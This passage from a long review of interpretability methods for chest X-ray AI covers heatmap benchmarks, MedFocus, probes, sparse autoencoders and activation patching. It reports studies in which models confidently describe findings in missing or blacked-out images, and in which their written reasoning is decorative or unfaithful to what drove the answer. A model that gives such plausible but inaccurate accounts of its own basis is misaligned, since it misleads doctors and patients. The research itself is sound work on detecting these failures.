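| Asking the model, then outlining the region it names | 37.6 | 21.8 | 8.3 | 9.1 | 86.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.5 | 20.3 | 8.5 | 12.0 | 68.9 |
| Occlusion | 22.2 | 20.6 | 13.6 | 22.1 | 43.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 11.7 | 13.1 | 9.4 | 15.1 | 30.4 |
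| Attention rollout | 2.7 | 2.8 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| MedFocus | 54.3 | 33.0 | 14.9 | 16.0 | 79.9 |

On VinDr-CXR, gradient-weighted attention (top row) never missed the region that mattered, but a box around the entire X-ray would also have a recall of 100%. The precision of such a box is the fraction of the image that the finding takes up. Gradient-weighted attention had a precision of 7.7%, so its boxes were about 13 times as large as the regions they were supposed to find and must have covered most of the image. It also had the best overlap of the 11 methods on the other two datasets, again with a recall of about 100%. Highlighting nearly everything therefore worked better on those datasets than any more selective method, mostly because the experts' boxes there are larger.

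The poor results are partly due to the step that turns heatmaps into boxes. The program kept the top tenth of each heatmap's values. When Xiong and colleagues tuned this cut-off separately for each method and model, the average overlap rose from 20% to 26% for occlusion and from 13% to 26% for integrated gradients. Such a big change from a minor setting suggests caution about the ranking of the methods. Even after tuning, about three quarters of the combined area was highlighted by only the method or only the experts.

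Grad-CAM also suits a vision-language model less well than a convolutional classifier. A vision-language model has no final set of maps that it averages into a score, so Xiong and colleagues had to apply Grad-CAM to whichever internal layer worked best on a set of practice questions. The exact breakdown of the score by image region that holds for a simple classifier no longer applies. Attention maps have a different weakness. Part of the network can attend to a region without the answer depending on it, as Muhumuza and Kalenzi's corner-focused attention head illustrated.

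### The answers that the benchmark leaves out

MedGround-Bench keeps only the cases in which the model used the region experts marked. It excludes patient C, because C's flag is wrong, and patient A if the model's answer depended on a drain outside the marked region. The benchmark therefore measures how well heatmaps work when a model relies on the disease, and its scores don't show whether the same heatmaps would expose a shortcut.

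MedGemma-4B, a model trained on medical data, had the largest share of usable samples. It answered 58% of the ImaGenome questions correctly, but only 20% of its samples passed all three checks, and the rest were discarded. Gemma3-4B, a general-purpose model of similar size, answered 85% correctly, but only 3% passed. Its high accuracy means little because every question asked about a finding that the experts had marked as present, so a model that almost always answered yes would score very well.

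Not all the correct but discarded answers should be counted as shortcuts. Radiologists judge whether a heart is enlarged by comparing its width with that of the chest, so some of the evidence lies outside any box around the heart. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that their checks may exclude such cases. RadEdit may also have failed to remove some findings completely.

The opposite mistake is also possible. RadEdit repaints everything in the box, so a drain that crosses the box may disappear along with the pneumothorax. A model that had relied on the drain would then change its answer, and it could look as if it had relied on the lung.

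### MedFocus

Xiong and colleagues' own method, MedFocus, asks which named part of the chest an answer depends on. It finds 11 regions, including the heart, each lung and each collarbone, by matching the X-ray with a normal one that already has them marked. It then blacks out each region in turn, along with a few pairs such as both lungs, and measures how much less likely the model's original answer becomes:

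Δ = sum over the answer's words of max(0, ln p(word, full image) − ln p(word, region blacked out))

Suppose the model's answer is the single word "yes", and blacking out the heart cuts its probability from 0.9 to 0.3. Then Δ is ln(0.9/0.3), or about 1.1. MedFocus uses the region with the largest Δ as the explanation. If blacking out a region never cuts the probability by more than a quarter, it uses the whole image instead.

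A black box might change a model's answer wherever it is in the image. Xiong and colleagues checked this by blacking out a box of the same size elsewhere in the image. The median probability of the original answer was 0.70 after blacking out this control box and 0.09 after blacking out the region MedFocus had chosen. MedFocus picks the region with the largest effect, so some difference was guaranteed, but the gap is too wide for that to explain all of it.

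MedFocus reached an overlap of 54% on ImaGenome and 33% on PadChest-GR, compared with 39% and 23% for the best existing methods. It had an advantage on ImaGenome because its 11 regions come from that dataset. On VinDr-CXR it reached only 14.9%, barely better than occlusion at 13.6%, and its precision was lower. The findings marked in VinDr-CXR are small, taking up less than a tenth of the image on average, and MedFocus often can't be more specific than a whole lung. Xiong and colleagues suggest adding finer regions, which should help with findings such as small nodules.

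Finer anatomical regions wouldn't show why a model flagged patient A. MedFocus has no region for a drain, a pacemaker or a side marker. If the model flags A because of a drain that crosses the left lung, blacking out the left lung also removes the drain, so MedFocus reports "left lung". That report is accurate, but it would wrongly reassure a doctor.

When the models reasoned in writing before answering, MedFocus's overlap with the experts' boxes was no better (53% on ImaGenome, against 54% for direct answers). But it fell back on the whole image much less often, which Xiong and colleagues take as a sign that writing out the steps makes models engage more consistently with the anatomy. The length of the text may be a simpler explanation. Δ adds up the falls in probability and ignores the rises, so a 100-word text can pass the threshold with an average fall of only 0.3% per word.

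### Findings without an image

Unlike a heatmap, written reasoning can name a feature, such as a chest drain or a thin white line with no lung markings beyond it. But it is only useful as an explanation if it reflects what the model computed.

For *CheXthought*, Sharma, Long and colleagues (2026) recorded 501 radiologists in 71 countries talking through chest X-rays while tracing the areas they were looking at. The dataset has 103,592 of these interpretations. They used it to train two vision-language models, one on the words alone and one on the words and the traced areas. They compared these with Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the model they had started from, and MedGemma 1.5. In one test, they asked each model to interpret a chest X-ray step by step without supplying an X-ray, and all four models reported disease every time.

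In a second test, Sharma and colleagues blacked out the region of each X-ray that contained the disease. MedGemma 1.5 still reported the disease in 47% of cases and Qwen3 in 20%. The two models trained on radiologists' reasoning did so in 6% and 4%. For pneumothorax, the rates were 75% for MedGemma 1.5 and 42% for Qwen3. Possible reasons include a drain outside the blacked-out area, some other sign of illness, and a tendency to mention common diseases.

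Several of MedGemma's percentages may be unreliable because they seem to come from very small groups (71.4%, for instance, is five out of seven). A low percentage isn't always a good sign, since a model that rarely reports disease will also rarely report it after the blacking out. In a separate test on NIH and MIMIC images, Qwen3 was right about only 4% of the images that showed disease.

Larger models have the same problem with missing images. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) tested leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on questions about images that weren't there. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. When repeatedly asked to diagnose non-existent medical images, including chest X-rays, Gemini 3 Pro named diseases more often than it called the image normal or declined to diagnose.

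They also trained a small text-only model on ReXVQA, a large set of questions and answers about chest X-rays, after removing all the images. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat every leading model they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Some of its written explanations were indistinguishable from the reference ones. The model can't have used a lung edge, a drain or anything else in an X-ray, so a model can evidently produce convincing visual reasoning without using an image.

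*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) explains why training can produce this behaviour. If the wording of a question nearly determines the answer, a model that ignores the image can get close to the lowest possible error, and more data of the same kind won't distinguish it from a model that uses the image. This is another case of the underspecification described by D'Amour and colleagues, with the question's wording as the shortcut. For 46% of the questions across the study's ten subject areas, at least one of five commercial models answered correctly without the image. Some of this is luck, since all five models had a chance to guess each answer. The improvement in accuracy from including the image ranged from about 1 percentage point in one area to 77 in another.

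A model that invents findings when it has no image might still use the image when it has one. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked inside two open vision-language models for evidence of whether they had used the image. They compared each model's responses to the same question with and without the image. If both responses gave the same answer in very similar words, the researchers labelled the response with the image as probably ignoring it. If the model objected that it couldn't answer without the image, they labelled the response with the image as probably using it. They then rephrased questions until they had pairs with the same image, nearly the same wording and opposite labels, and trained simple classifiers to predict the label from the model's activations while it had the image.

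On VQA-RAD, a set of questions about several kinds of radiology image, these classifiers were right 75% of the time for one model and 72% for the other, where guessing would give 50%. Classifiers given the difference in activations between the two responses in a pair reached 97% and 96%. So responses whose text seems equally based on the image can have measurably different activations. The labels are only a proxy, since a model may use an image and still reach the answer it would have guessed without it. Ben-Levi and colleagues did not test whether these activations cause the behaviour and left that to later work.

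### Editing the reasoning to see whether the answer changes

A more direct way to test written reasoning is to change it and see whether the answer changes. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, using 14 language models and four sets of text-only, multiple-choice medical questions. They cut the reasoning short, deleted steps, swapped key words or changed the order, and let the model continue from the altered text. The median change in accuracy was about zero, and 11 of the 14 models stayed within 1.6 percentage points of their original score. Nine of the models also answered without any written reasoning and did about as well.

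Xu and colleagues then edited the questions, for example by changing a patient's age, turning "mild" into "severe" or reversing a symptom. In 73% of cases, the change didn't appear in the reasoning and the answer stayed the same. When asked about preventing chronic mountain sickness, one model reasoned about acute mountain sickness, the subject of the original question. Two clinicians reviewed a sample of the edits and judged that keeping the same answer was usually defensible. Even so, reasoning based on the edited question should have included the new details, which appeared only about a tenth of the time.

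Xu and colleagues call this kind of reasoning decorative, meaning that it doesn't drive the answer. They distinguish it from unfaithful reasoning, which misdescribes what did drive the answer. Decorative reasoning could still be accurate, just as a doctor who recognises a disease at a glance can list the right signs afterwards. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) cites a smaller experiment with a similar result, in which Afolabi and colleagues removed reasoning steps one at a time. Only about 10% of the steps affected the model's prediction.

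Experiments on models that take images have had more mixed results. In *Position, Not Provenance*, Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026) took the reasoning that two medical vision-language models had written about VQA-RAD images and changed a single clinical detail, such as the side, size or presence of a finding. They used only edits that implied a different answer. They then returned the edited text to the model, either as evidence in the prompt or as the beginning of the model's own response, which the model continued.

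| Model | Followed the edit, as evidence | Followed the edit, as its own text |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med | 33% | 74% |
| MedGemma | 56% | 62% |

Harmless rewording changed at most about 3% of the answers, so the models were responding to the clinical content. For LLaVA-Med, whether the reasoning appears to matter depends mostly on how the experimenters supply it. It appears to matter with the second method but not with the first.

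The models' written reasoning helps reconcile these results with those of Xu and colleagues. LLaVA-Med's reasoning averaged 11 words, such as "the cardiac silhouette appears to be enlarged in the image". When the question is whether the heart is enlarged, that sentence nearly gives the answer, so a model can follow an edited version with little reasoning. Xu and colleagues mostly disrupted longer arguments and left the question visible, so their models could work out the answer from scratch. The type of edit also mattered. When the edited text was presented as their own reasoning, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma followed 86% and 74% of the edits that reversed whether a finding was present, but only 17% and 47% of those that swapped left and right. The left-right figures come from only 29 and 38 questions, but naming the wrong side could lead a doctor to put a drain into the healthy side of the chest.

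*Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* (2026) found that asking models to reason step by step about medical images often made them less accurate than asking for a direct answer. If written reasoning can lower accuracy, it must affect at least some of the answers.

### Sounding consistent and computing consistently

For a written explanation of an X-ray to be faithful, what the model finds in the image has to determine what it writes, and what it writes has to determine the answer, or at least describe what did. Bhowal and colleagues tested the second link, from text to answer. A model could pass their test and still mislead. Suppose a model detects patient C's drain, writes "there is a visible pleural line, consistent with pneumothorax", and then answers yes because of that sentence. Editing the sentence would change the answer, so the reasoning would count as driving it, even though the model wrote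 the sentence because of the drain and there is no pleural line.

People reading the text can't easily detect this, because they can judge only whether it makes sense and fits the image. Sharma and colleagues had three radiologists rate explanations of 300 X-rays from 1 to 5 without knowing who or what had written them. Radiologists' explanations averaged 4.81, GPT-5.2's 4.14 and MedGemma 1.5's 4.13. One of the four criteria, "causal support", measured whether the observations in the text supported its conclusions. MedGemma 1.5 scored 3.99 on this, even though it still reported nearly half of the diseases after the researchers had blacked them out on the X-rays.

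A model can give the same explanation for two similar X-rays without using the same computation. It might mention a lung edge for both patients A and C, but have used the lung for A and the drain for C. It can also use the same computation for both and explain them differently. Radiologists, too, can agree on a diagnosis but explain it differently. In Sharma and colleagues' data, they agreed almost perfectly on which X-rays showed a pneumothorax (0.92 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement), but two radiologists' explanations of the same X-ray had an average similarity of only 0.35 on a standard measure of meaning.

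### Explanations as leads

Heatmaps and written explanations are most useful for suggesting what to test. In DeGrave and colleagues' work on COVID-19 detectors, heatmaps often highlighted the side markers on the X-rays. This proved little by itself, and the evidence came from swapping the markers between images.

The same approach works for written explanations. If a model writes that it has found a pleural line, a researcher can remove the line from the image and leave the drain, then restore the line and remove the drain. If the answer changes only when the drain is removed, that contradicts the explanation. This test takes more work than reading the text, and the edits must not alter anything else in the image, but it would show when a model relies on a shortcut that its explanation doesn't mention.

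Tests of this kind can also show when an explanation is wrong and the model is fine. Both of the models that Sharma and colleagues trained nearly always stopped reporting a disease when its region was blacked out, so they seem to have needed that region. Yet the models' Grad-CAM heatmaps barely matched the areas that radiologists had traced. The average correlation was 0.08 for the model trained on words alone and zero for the one also trained on the traced areas. Grad-CAM also did poorly on vision-language models in MedGround-Bench, so the mismatch may be due more to the heatmaps than to the models.

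Another option is to build a system that explains its answer using the same measurements that produced it. *CXReasonAgent* (Lee, Yoon and Choi, 2026) describes a chest X-ray assistant whose language model is not given the image. The model selects from a set of measuring tools, which return a number and the medical rule for interpreting it, and then puts the result into words. To check for an enlarged heart, the tool divides the width of the heart by the width of the chest, and it can draw both lines on the X-ray for a doctor to check. In one example the ratio was 0.42, which is normal, while MedGemma estimated it at about 0.6 and diagnosed an enlarged heart. A manual review found the tools' measurements reliable in 1,198 of 1,200 cases.

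As long as the language model repeats the tool's result correctly, the explanation can't differ from the reason for the diagnosis. But the system covers only 12 tasks, all of which Lee and colleagues could write explicit rules for. It also can't explain the many existing classifiers that learned their own rules from labels. Researchers have to look at the features inside one of those classifiers to find out whether it used the lung or the drain.

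## Reading the features inside a model

For a single X-ray, each layer of a network produces hundreds or thousands of unlabeled activations. Researchers have two main tools for interpreting them. A linear probe tests whether a layer's activations contain information the researcher has chosen in advance, such as whether a drain is present. A sparse autoencoder splits the activations into features that the researcher doesn't have to specify. For patient A, either tool could show whether the model represents the drain, the edge of the collapsed lung, or both.

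### Training a probe

A linear probe is a very simple classifier that researchers attach to one layer of a finished network. They freeze the network's weights, run labelled images through it, and record the activations a₁, a₂ and so on at that layer. Then they train only the probe:

probe score = σ(v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + … + c)

The v's and c are the probe's own weights. In a convolutional network, researchers usually average each map first, so the probe does the same calculation as the network's last step but at an earlier layer. If the probe predicts the labels of new images, the layer contains information about those labels that a weighted sum can extract.

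A probe can be trained on labels for the disease or for anything else recorded about the images. It can also detect information that isn't visible in a plot. When Sourget and colleagues plotted one chest X-ray model's activations along their main directions of variation, they saw no clear grouping by patient traits, but simple classifiers could predict those traits from the activations.

### Noise shows up early, squares late

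Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, used probes to find how deep in a network a shortcut starts to have an effect. They took 2,914 training images from CheXpert, half with a pneumothorax and half with no findings, and added artificial shortcuts that predicted the label perfectly. One shortcut was faint random noise across the whole image, to imitate the traces a scanner leaves. The others were small squares, in a fixed or varying position, to imitate hospital tags and treatment devices. They trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small convolutional network, on each altered version of the images and another on the originals.

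Boland and colleagues then attached probes at successive layers, trained them to predict pneumothorax, and measured how far each probe's score was from 0.5, which they call its confidence. In the network trained with noise, confidence was far higher than normal in the earliest layers. In the networks trained with squares, this happened only in later layers. They suggest that noise is a simple pattern that needs little processing, while a localised shape needs more. They saw similar results in other datasets and network designs.

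The shortcuts had taken over completely. With the noise or the fixed square, the networks caught every pneumothorax that came with the shortcut and none that came without it. To repair this, Boland and colleagues first trained a "teacher" network on a fifth of the data, without any shortcuts. They then trained a "student" on the remaining images, shortcuts included, and penalised it whenever its probes disagreed with the teacher's. These are the AUROCs on test images in which the shortcut was equally common with and without the disease:

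| Training | Noise | Fixed square | Moving square |
|---|---|---|---|
| On clean images | 0.709 | 0.755 | 0.752 |
| On images with the shortcut | 0.489 | 0.533 | 0.554 |
| With the shortcut, teacher guiding the final output only | 0.606 | 0.640 | 0.684 |
| With the shortcut, teacher guiding inner layers too | 0.689 | 0.747 | 0.761 |

Most of the improvement came from guiding the inner layers. The repair was less complete for the noise shortcut. The student's detection rate was still 38 percentage points higher for pneumothoraces with the shortcut than for those without it, compared with a 13-point gap for a network trained on clean images. The method also needs images that someone has checked for shortcuts, which are hard to collect when nobody knows what the shortcuts are.

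One unrepaired network, trained with moving squares, scored a surprisingly high 0.704 on test images without squares, not far below the 0.754 of the network trained on clean images. It had learned to detect something in the lungs but hardly used it when a square was available.

### Probing MedCLIP for drains

Boland and colleagues knew what the shortcut was because they had added it. Pedersen and colleagues applied the same method to real shortcuts in MedCLIP, whose image network is a frozen ResNet-50 with 16 blocks of layers. They attached a probe to each block and a 17th to the final output. They trained the probes to detect pneumothorax in the NIH images and then compared test images with and without drains.

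The probes' confidence stayed low through the first 13 blocks and differed between the groups from block 13 onwards. It rose to between 0.35 and 0.41, out of a maximum of 0.5, for images with a pneumothorax. It stayed below 0.25 for images without one, but was higher for those that showed a drain. Pedersen and colleagues see this late change as consistent with a localised shortcut, like Boland's squares.

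It is also consistent with a model that detects the disease. The edge of a collapsed lung is localised too, and confidence rose for pneumothorax patients with and without drains. Confidence doesn't show whether a probe predicts pneumothorax or its absence, so the higher values for patients like C could mean stronger predictions of either. The final probe did only slightly better on cases with drains, and the drain labels were unreliable.

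Even a clear result would have been hard to attribute to MedCLIP. The probes learned from images in which drains and pneumothorax often occur together, so a probe could learn on its own to use drains as a shortcut, as long as MedCLIP's activations contain information about drains.

The researchers also probed MedCLIP on PadChest. For pneumothorax, confidence jumped at block 3, which resembles Boland's noise and might reflect differences between two manufacturers' scanners. But only 82 test images showed a pneumothorax, and only four of those came from one of the manufacturers. For cardiomegaly, which had far more positive cases, the final probe's AUROC was 0.905 and the curves for the two scanners were much the same.

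### Why one unit can respond to several things

A probe can only detect something that has a label, and nobody has labelled most of what appears in a chest X-ray. Researchers could instead look at the images that most activate each unit in the network, but this often fails because a single unit can respond to several unrelated things.

The usual explanation is called superposition. A network may benefit from representing many more features than a layer has units, so it stores each feature as a pattern across several units, known as a direction, and lets the patterns overlap. The overlap does little harm as long as each image contains only a few of the features. Here is an invented example with two units and three features:

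| Feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lung edge | 1 | 0 |
| Drain | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Pacemaker | 0 | 1 |

Unit 1 responds to lung edges and drains, and unit 2 responds to drains and pacemakers, so neither has a single meaning. If both units have an activation of 0.7, the simplest explanation is a drain, but a faint lung edge together with a faint pacemaker would produce the same activations.

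### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, looks for the simplest explanation of this kind. It is a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It rewrites the list of activations a as a much longer list of feature strengths f, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the original from it:

f = max(0, E(a − d) + e)

â = Df + d

E and D are grids of weights called the encoder and the decoder, and d and e are lists of constants. The max sets negative feature strengths to zero, and â is the rebuilt version of a. Each column of D is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimise

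loss = |a − â|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activations. The second is a penalty on the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the penalty's weight. In the example above, explaining the two activations of 0.7 as a drain gives a total strength of 1, while explaining them as a lung edge and a pacemaker gives 1.4, so training favors the drain. Some newer versions replace the penalty with a rule that keeps only the strongest features, and both kinds can be trained without labels.

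The penalty can also merge features that should stay separate. Suppose the directions for a lung edge and a drain are at right angles and each has length 1, and that both features appear together at a strength of 1. The penalty would be 2 for two separate features. One combined feature, pointing halfway between them, would rebuild the activations just as well with a penalty of √2, or about 1.4. The more often doctors drain pneumothoraces, the more the penalty favours a single feature for "pneumothorax with a drain". An SAE with enough features could learn both the combined feature and the separate ones, but the loss doesn't require it to.

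### Five studies of radiology models

Researchers have trained SAEs on several kinds of medical model. *An X-ray Is Worth 15 Features* (Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues, 2024) describes SAE-Rad, a report-writing system built on an existing image network, RAD-DINO. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues, 2025) examines MAIRA-2, a vision-language model that writes reports. *MedSAE* (Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues, 2025) examines MedCLIP, and *CXR-LanIC* (Tang, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) describes features from a classifier for five findings, including cardiomegaly and effusion. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (Wesp, Holland and colleagues, 2026) covers CT and MRI scans of normal anatomy, so its results are relevant to the method but not to chest disease.

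| Network | Images used for the SAE | Features |
|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO | MIMIC-CXR | 49,152 |
| MAIRA-2 | MIMIC-CXR, with report text | 16,384 |
| MedCLIP | CheXpert | 8,192 |
| Classifier built on BiomedCLIP | MIMIC-CXR, with report text | about 5,000, selected from 1.5 million |
| BiomedParse and DINOv3 | CT and MRI | up to 8,192 for each network |

An SAE's features should at least account for the activations they came from. The MedCLIP features explained 98% of the variation in the activations, with only about 16 active for a typical image. However, 30% were never active. Wesp and colleagues' best SAE explained 94% for BiomedParse, a network trained on medical images, and 84% for DINOv3, a general-purpose one.

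These percentages show that the SAEs lost little information, but not that their features mean anything. Wesp and colleagues showed this by training SAEs on a copy of BiomedParse with random weights, which had learned nothing. The best of these SAEs still explained 92% of the variation. But classifiers that used the random network's features to recognise anatomy had AUROCs of only 0.61 to 0.65, compared with 0.91 for BiomedParse's original activations.

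A better test is therefore how well classifiers perform with only a few features. With ten features from BiomedParse, they reached an AUROC of about 0.80, which is 87.8% of the original. Because guessing already scores 0.5, a fairer measure is how much of the original network's advantage over guessing they kept, which was 73%. With ten features from DINOv3, classifiers kept 82.4% of the original AUROC and about 61% of the advantage.

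SAE-Rad tests its features by using them to write reports. A language model writes a description of each feature from the radiologists' reports on the images that activate that feature most. To report on a new X-ray, SAE-Rad combines the descriptions of the active features. On a measure of factual accuracy that runs from 0 to 100, these reports scored 37.2, compared with 30.0 for copying the report of the most similar training image, 36.9 for a specialised model called CheXagent, and 50.4 for MAIRA-2. When one radiologist corrected 30 reports from three systems, SAE-Rad's needed 7% fewer edits than the others' and had about half the rate of significant errors. The features evidently carry a good deal of clinical information. However, a description can omit what a feature responds to if radiologists don't mention it in their reports, as may be the case for scanner noise.

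### How many features have a clear meaning

Researchers usually check a feature's description by asking an AI model to predict, from the description alone, which new examples will activate the feature. Bouzid and colleagues did this for nearly all of MAIRA-2's 16,384 features, scoring the predictions on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed examples and false alarms. Only 288 features (1.8%) scored above 0.75, and 46% scored below 0.5, which is about what guessing would achieve. Many of the weak descriptions were generic, such as one about comparing current and earlier images. The language model that wrote them saw only text, so it would have had trouble describing a purely visual feature.

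Renzulli and colleagues showed MedGemma the X-rays that activated each MedCLIP feature and asked what the images had in common. Twenty-one distinct descriptions let MedGemma pick out the right images more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. MedCLIP's own units produced only two such descriptions. But 21 is few for 8,192 features, and MedGemma both wrote and tested the descriptions. A radiologist would need to check its judgement, given how often a later version of MedGemma reported diseases that had been blacked out of the images.

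In a second comparison, Renzulli and colleagues measured how widely each feature's correlations were spread over CheXpert's 14 labels, and found a smaller improvement. On a scale from 0 (a single label) to 3.8 (all 14 equally), the SAE features averaged 2.25 and MedCLIP's own units averaged 2.38.

The descriptions of the CT and MRI features scored better. For each feature, a vision-language model had to choose the correct description from five. It chose correctly for 70 of 100 features from BiomedParse and 83 of 100 from DINOv3. But Wesp and colleagues had selected the 100 features in each network that responded most consistently to particular organs, so the success rate for all features is probably lower.

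### Do drains and diseases get separate features?

SAE-Rad has one feature for a pacemaker and another for fluid on one side of the chest. Abdulaal and colleagues also trained an image generator to draw X-rays from RAD-DINO's activations, then changed one feature at a time. In their examples, they could add or remove a pacemaker and an enlarged heart independently of each other. This is encouraging because pacemakers and enlarged hearts often occur in the same patients.

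MAIRA-2 has a feature for the placement or removal of chest tubes, with a score of 0.96, and a separate feature for pleural effusion, with a score of 0.84. These features may represent language more than X-rays. MAIRA-2 can take a patient's earlier report as input along with the images, and Bouzid and colleagues kept only one of the 1,369 sets of activations that represent each image. The chest tube feature could respond to the words "chest tube" in the text even if the model hasn't found a tube in the image.

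The features from MedCLIP are more mixed. Of the 21 best descriptions, four mention a device, and all four also mention a disease. Only one describes a pneumothorax, and it adds "multiple lines/tubes in place". If that description is right, the feature would be active for patient A but wouldn't show whether the model had found the lung edge or the tube. Several other descriptions, including those for effusion and an enlarged heart, mention no device, but these features may still respond to devices that MedGemma left out.

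Tang and colleagues sorted their 5,000 features, which they call patterns, into groups, including 400 for devices, 500 for artefacts and 600 for the space around the lungs. These look like the categories needed to tell a drain from a pneumothorax. But they had not yet named the individual patterns or asked radiologists to check them. Their method also takes both the X-ray and the radiologist's report as input, so a pattern for devices could again come from the text.

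The usual tests of descriptions don't show whether a feature responds to the pneumothorax or the drain, because they compare images that activate the feature with random images that don't. Most random X-rays show neither, so a description that mentions either one could pass. Comparing patients B and C would be a better test. A pure drain feature should be active for C and inactive for B, and a pure lung-edge feature should do the opposite.

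### Present in the model, but used?

Even if an SAE finds a clean drain feature that is active for patient A, this doesn't show that the model flagged A because of the drain. Fel, Kowal and colleagues, who have used SAE features to correct a classifier trained on CheXpert, give the example of a model that screens job applications (*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, 2026). Such a model may represent an applicant's gender and still ignore it when making the decision.

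A probe can find information that has nothing to do with the model's task. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (2021) describes an experiment that froze a network trained only on ordinary photographs and trained a new final layer to predict patients' race from chest X-rays. It reached AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.79, about the same as the 0.78 to 0.80 for a network trained to detect disease in chest X-rays. The first network's training included no X-rays, so it can't have learned to extract race from them. The second network's similar score is therefore not evidence that it uses race to diagnose disease.

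*Shortcut or Overlap?* (2026), which covers models for eye images and chest X-rays, likewise found that how strongly a model encodes a trait does not predict how much the model relies on that trait.

To test whether a model uses the information it encodes, researchers have to change its activations and see what happens. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) deleted information about age, sex and race from the activations of frozen chest X-ray networks, then trained small classifiers on what remained. Classifiers trained on BiomedCLIP's original activations wrongly called sick patients healthy more often if they were under 40 than if they were in the largest age group, by 16.7 percentage points. After the deletion, the gap was 5.4 points. The classifiers had apparently been using something that the deletion removed, probably age. But a probe identified sex more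 accurately than age in the original activations (AUROCs of 0.89 and 0.78), and the gap between the sexes was close to zero both before and after the deletion.

The same experiment shows that a failed probe doesn't prove the information is missing, either. In RAD-DINO, a linear probe's AUROC for sex fell from 0.998 to 0.683 after the deletion, but a slightly more complex probe still scored 0.994. The information was still there, mostly in a form that a linear probe couldn't extract.

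Bouzid and colleagues used a technique called steering, strengthening one feature at a time in MAIRA-2's activations while the model wrote reports on 7,906 X-ray studies. If a feature controls what its description suggests, strengthening it should change that part of the report and nothing else. Even for the feature that worked best, this happened in only 11.3% of reports. Strengthening the effusion feature changed both the effusion findings and something else in 27.4% of reports. Across all the features tested, about 35% of reports didn't change. Strengthening a feature for "immediate notification of findings by telephone" led the model to add a pneumothorax to one report.

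These results suggest that a good description of a feature doesn't prove what the feature does, but MAIRA-2 may still use the features. If a report already mentions an effusion, strengthening the effusion feature wouldn't be expected to change it. The researchers also added the same amount at every word, which doesn't happen when the model runs normally.

A model can contain information without using it. The clearest demonstration comes from a much simpler task than reading X-rays. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025), a vision transformer learned to count black squares and rectangles on a blank background, and got every test image right. Huang and Chang trained probes to read the total from different parts of the network. They also used activation patching, replacing some of the network's activations with those from another image to see whether the output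 changed.

Probing and replacing activations gave different results for both the object patches and the CLS token. In the final layers, a probe could read the total from the patches containing the objects more than 90% of the time, but replacing those patches' activations didn't change the answer. The CLS token, which the network uses to produce its answer, also contained the total by the middle layers, but replacing it changed the answer only in the final layers.

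The object patches in the middle layers showed the opposite pattern. Probes could barely read the total from them, yet replacing their activations changed the answer. In one test, the researchers replaced the activations for a square that was alone in its image with those for the same square in an image with two objects. The network's answer changed from one to two, although the square was the same in both images.

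Huang and Chang suggest that the middle layers are still collecting information from the object patches, while by the final layers the CLS token already contains the information needed for the answer. They call this explanation preliminary, and they tested only one network on very simple images. In tests with three or four objects, replacing the middle-layer activations usually moved the answer toward the correct total without reaching it.

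If a chest X-ray model behaves similarly, a probe could detect patient A's drain in activations that no longer affect the score, or miss it in the layer where the drain does affect the score. An SAE has the same weakness, because it learns to rebuild activations whether or not the rest of the network uses them. The CXR-LanIC system avoids the problem by training a new classifier whose score is a weighted sum of its patterns, so each pattern's contribution is easy to see. But those contributions explain the new classifier's diagnoses, not the original's. To explain the original's, researchers have to change the activations that represent the drain and see whether patient A's score changes.

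## Tracing a circuit from image to diagnosis

Activation patching, which Huang and Chang used to study counting, can also test why a model flagged patient A, who has both a pneumothorax and a drain. It takes three runs:

1. Run A's X-ray through the model and record the score.
2. Run an altered copy, such as one with the drain edited out, and record every part's activations.
3. Run A's original X-ray again, but replace one part's activations with those from the copy. Let the rest of the network compute as usual and record the new score.

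The effect of the part is the difference between the two scores for the original X-ray:

effect = s(original) − s(original, with the part's activations from the copy)

In the invented network with a lung-edge map and a tube map, patient A's weighted sum before σ is s = 3 + 3 − 1 = 5. The tube map falls to 0 in the copy of the image without a drain, so swapping in that value gives s = 3 + 0 − 1 = 2, an effect of 3. Swapping the lung-edge map changes nothing, because the lung looks the same in both images. After σ, the tube map's effect would look much smaller (a drop from 0.99 to 0.88), which is a reason to measure s instead.

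Some researchers instead set the part's activations to zero or to their average, which doesn't require a copy. But this removes all the information the part carries. If one unit responds to both drains and lung edges, setting it to zero removes its response to both, while using a copy that differs only in the drain changes only the drain's contribution.

In a transformer, researchers can also use path patching, which swaps only what one part passes to one other part. Each part reads the sum of earlier outputs, so researchers can build its input from some outputs of the original run and others from the copy's run. This can show, for example, that an attention head passes information about the drain to one later block but not to another.

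### Necessary and sufficient parts

Barez and colleagues call a circuit necessary for a behaviour if replacing the circuit's activations weakens the behaviour. They call it sufficient if the behaviour persists when researchers replace all activations outside the circuit.

We can run the model on a copy of A's X-ray that shows neither the pneumothorax nor the drain. If we replace only the tube map's activations with those from the copy, the sum is 2 and the model still flags A. If we replace all the activations except the tube map's, the sum is again 2. The tube map is therefore sufficient for the flag but not necessary, and the same is true of the lung-edge map. We can't single out either map as the cause of the flag, but we can still ask how much each contributed to the sum.

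Kim, Kim and colleagues, in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, use this formula for a circuit's share of a model's output:

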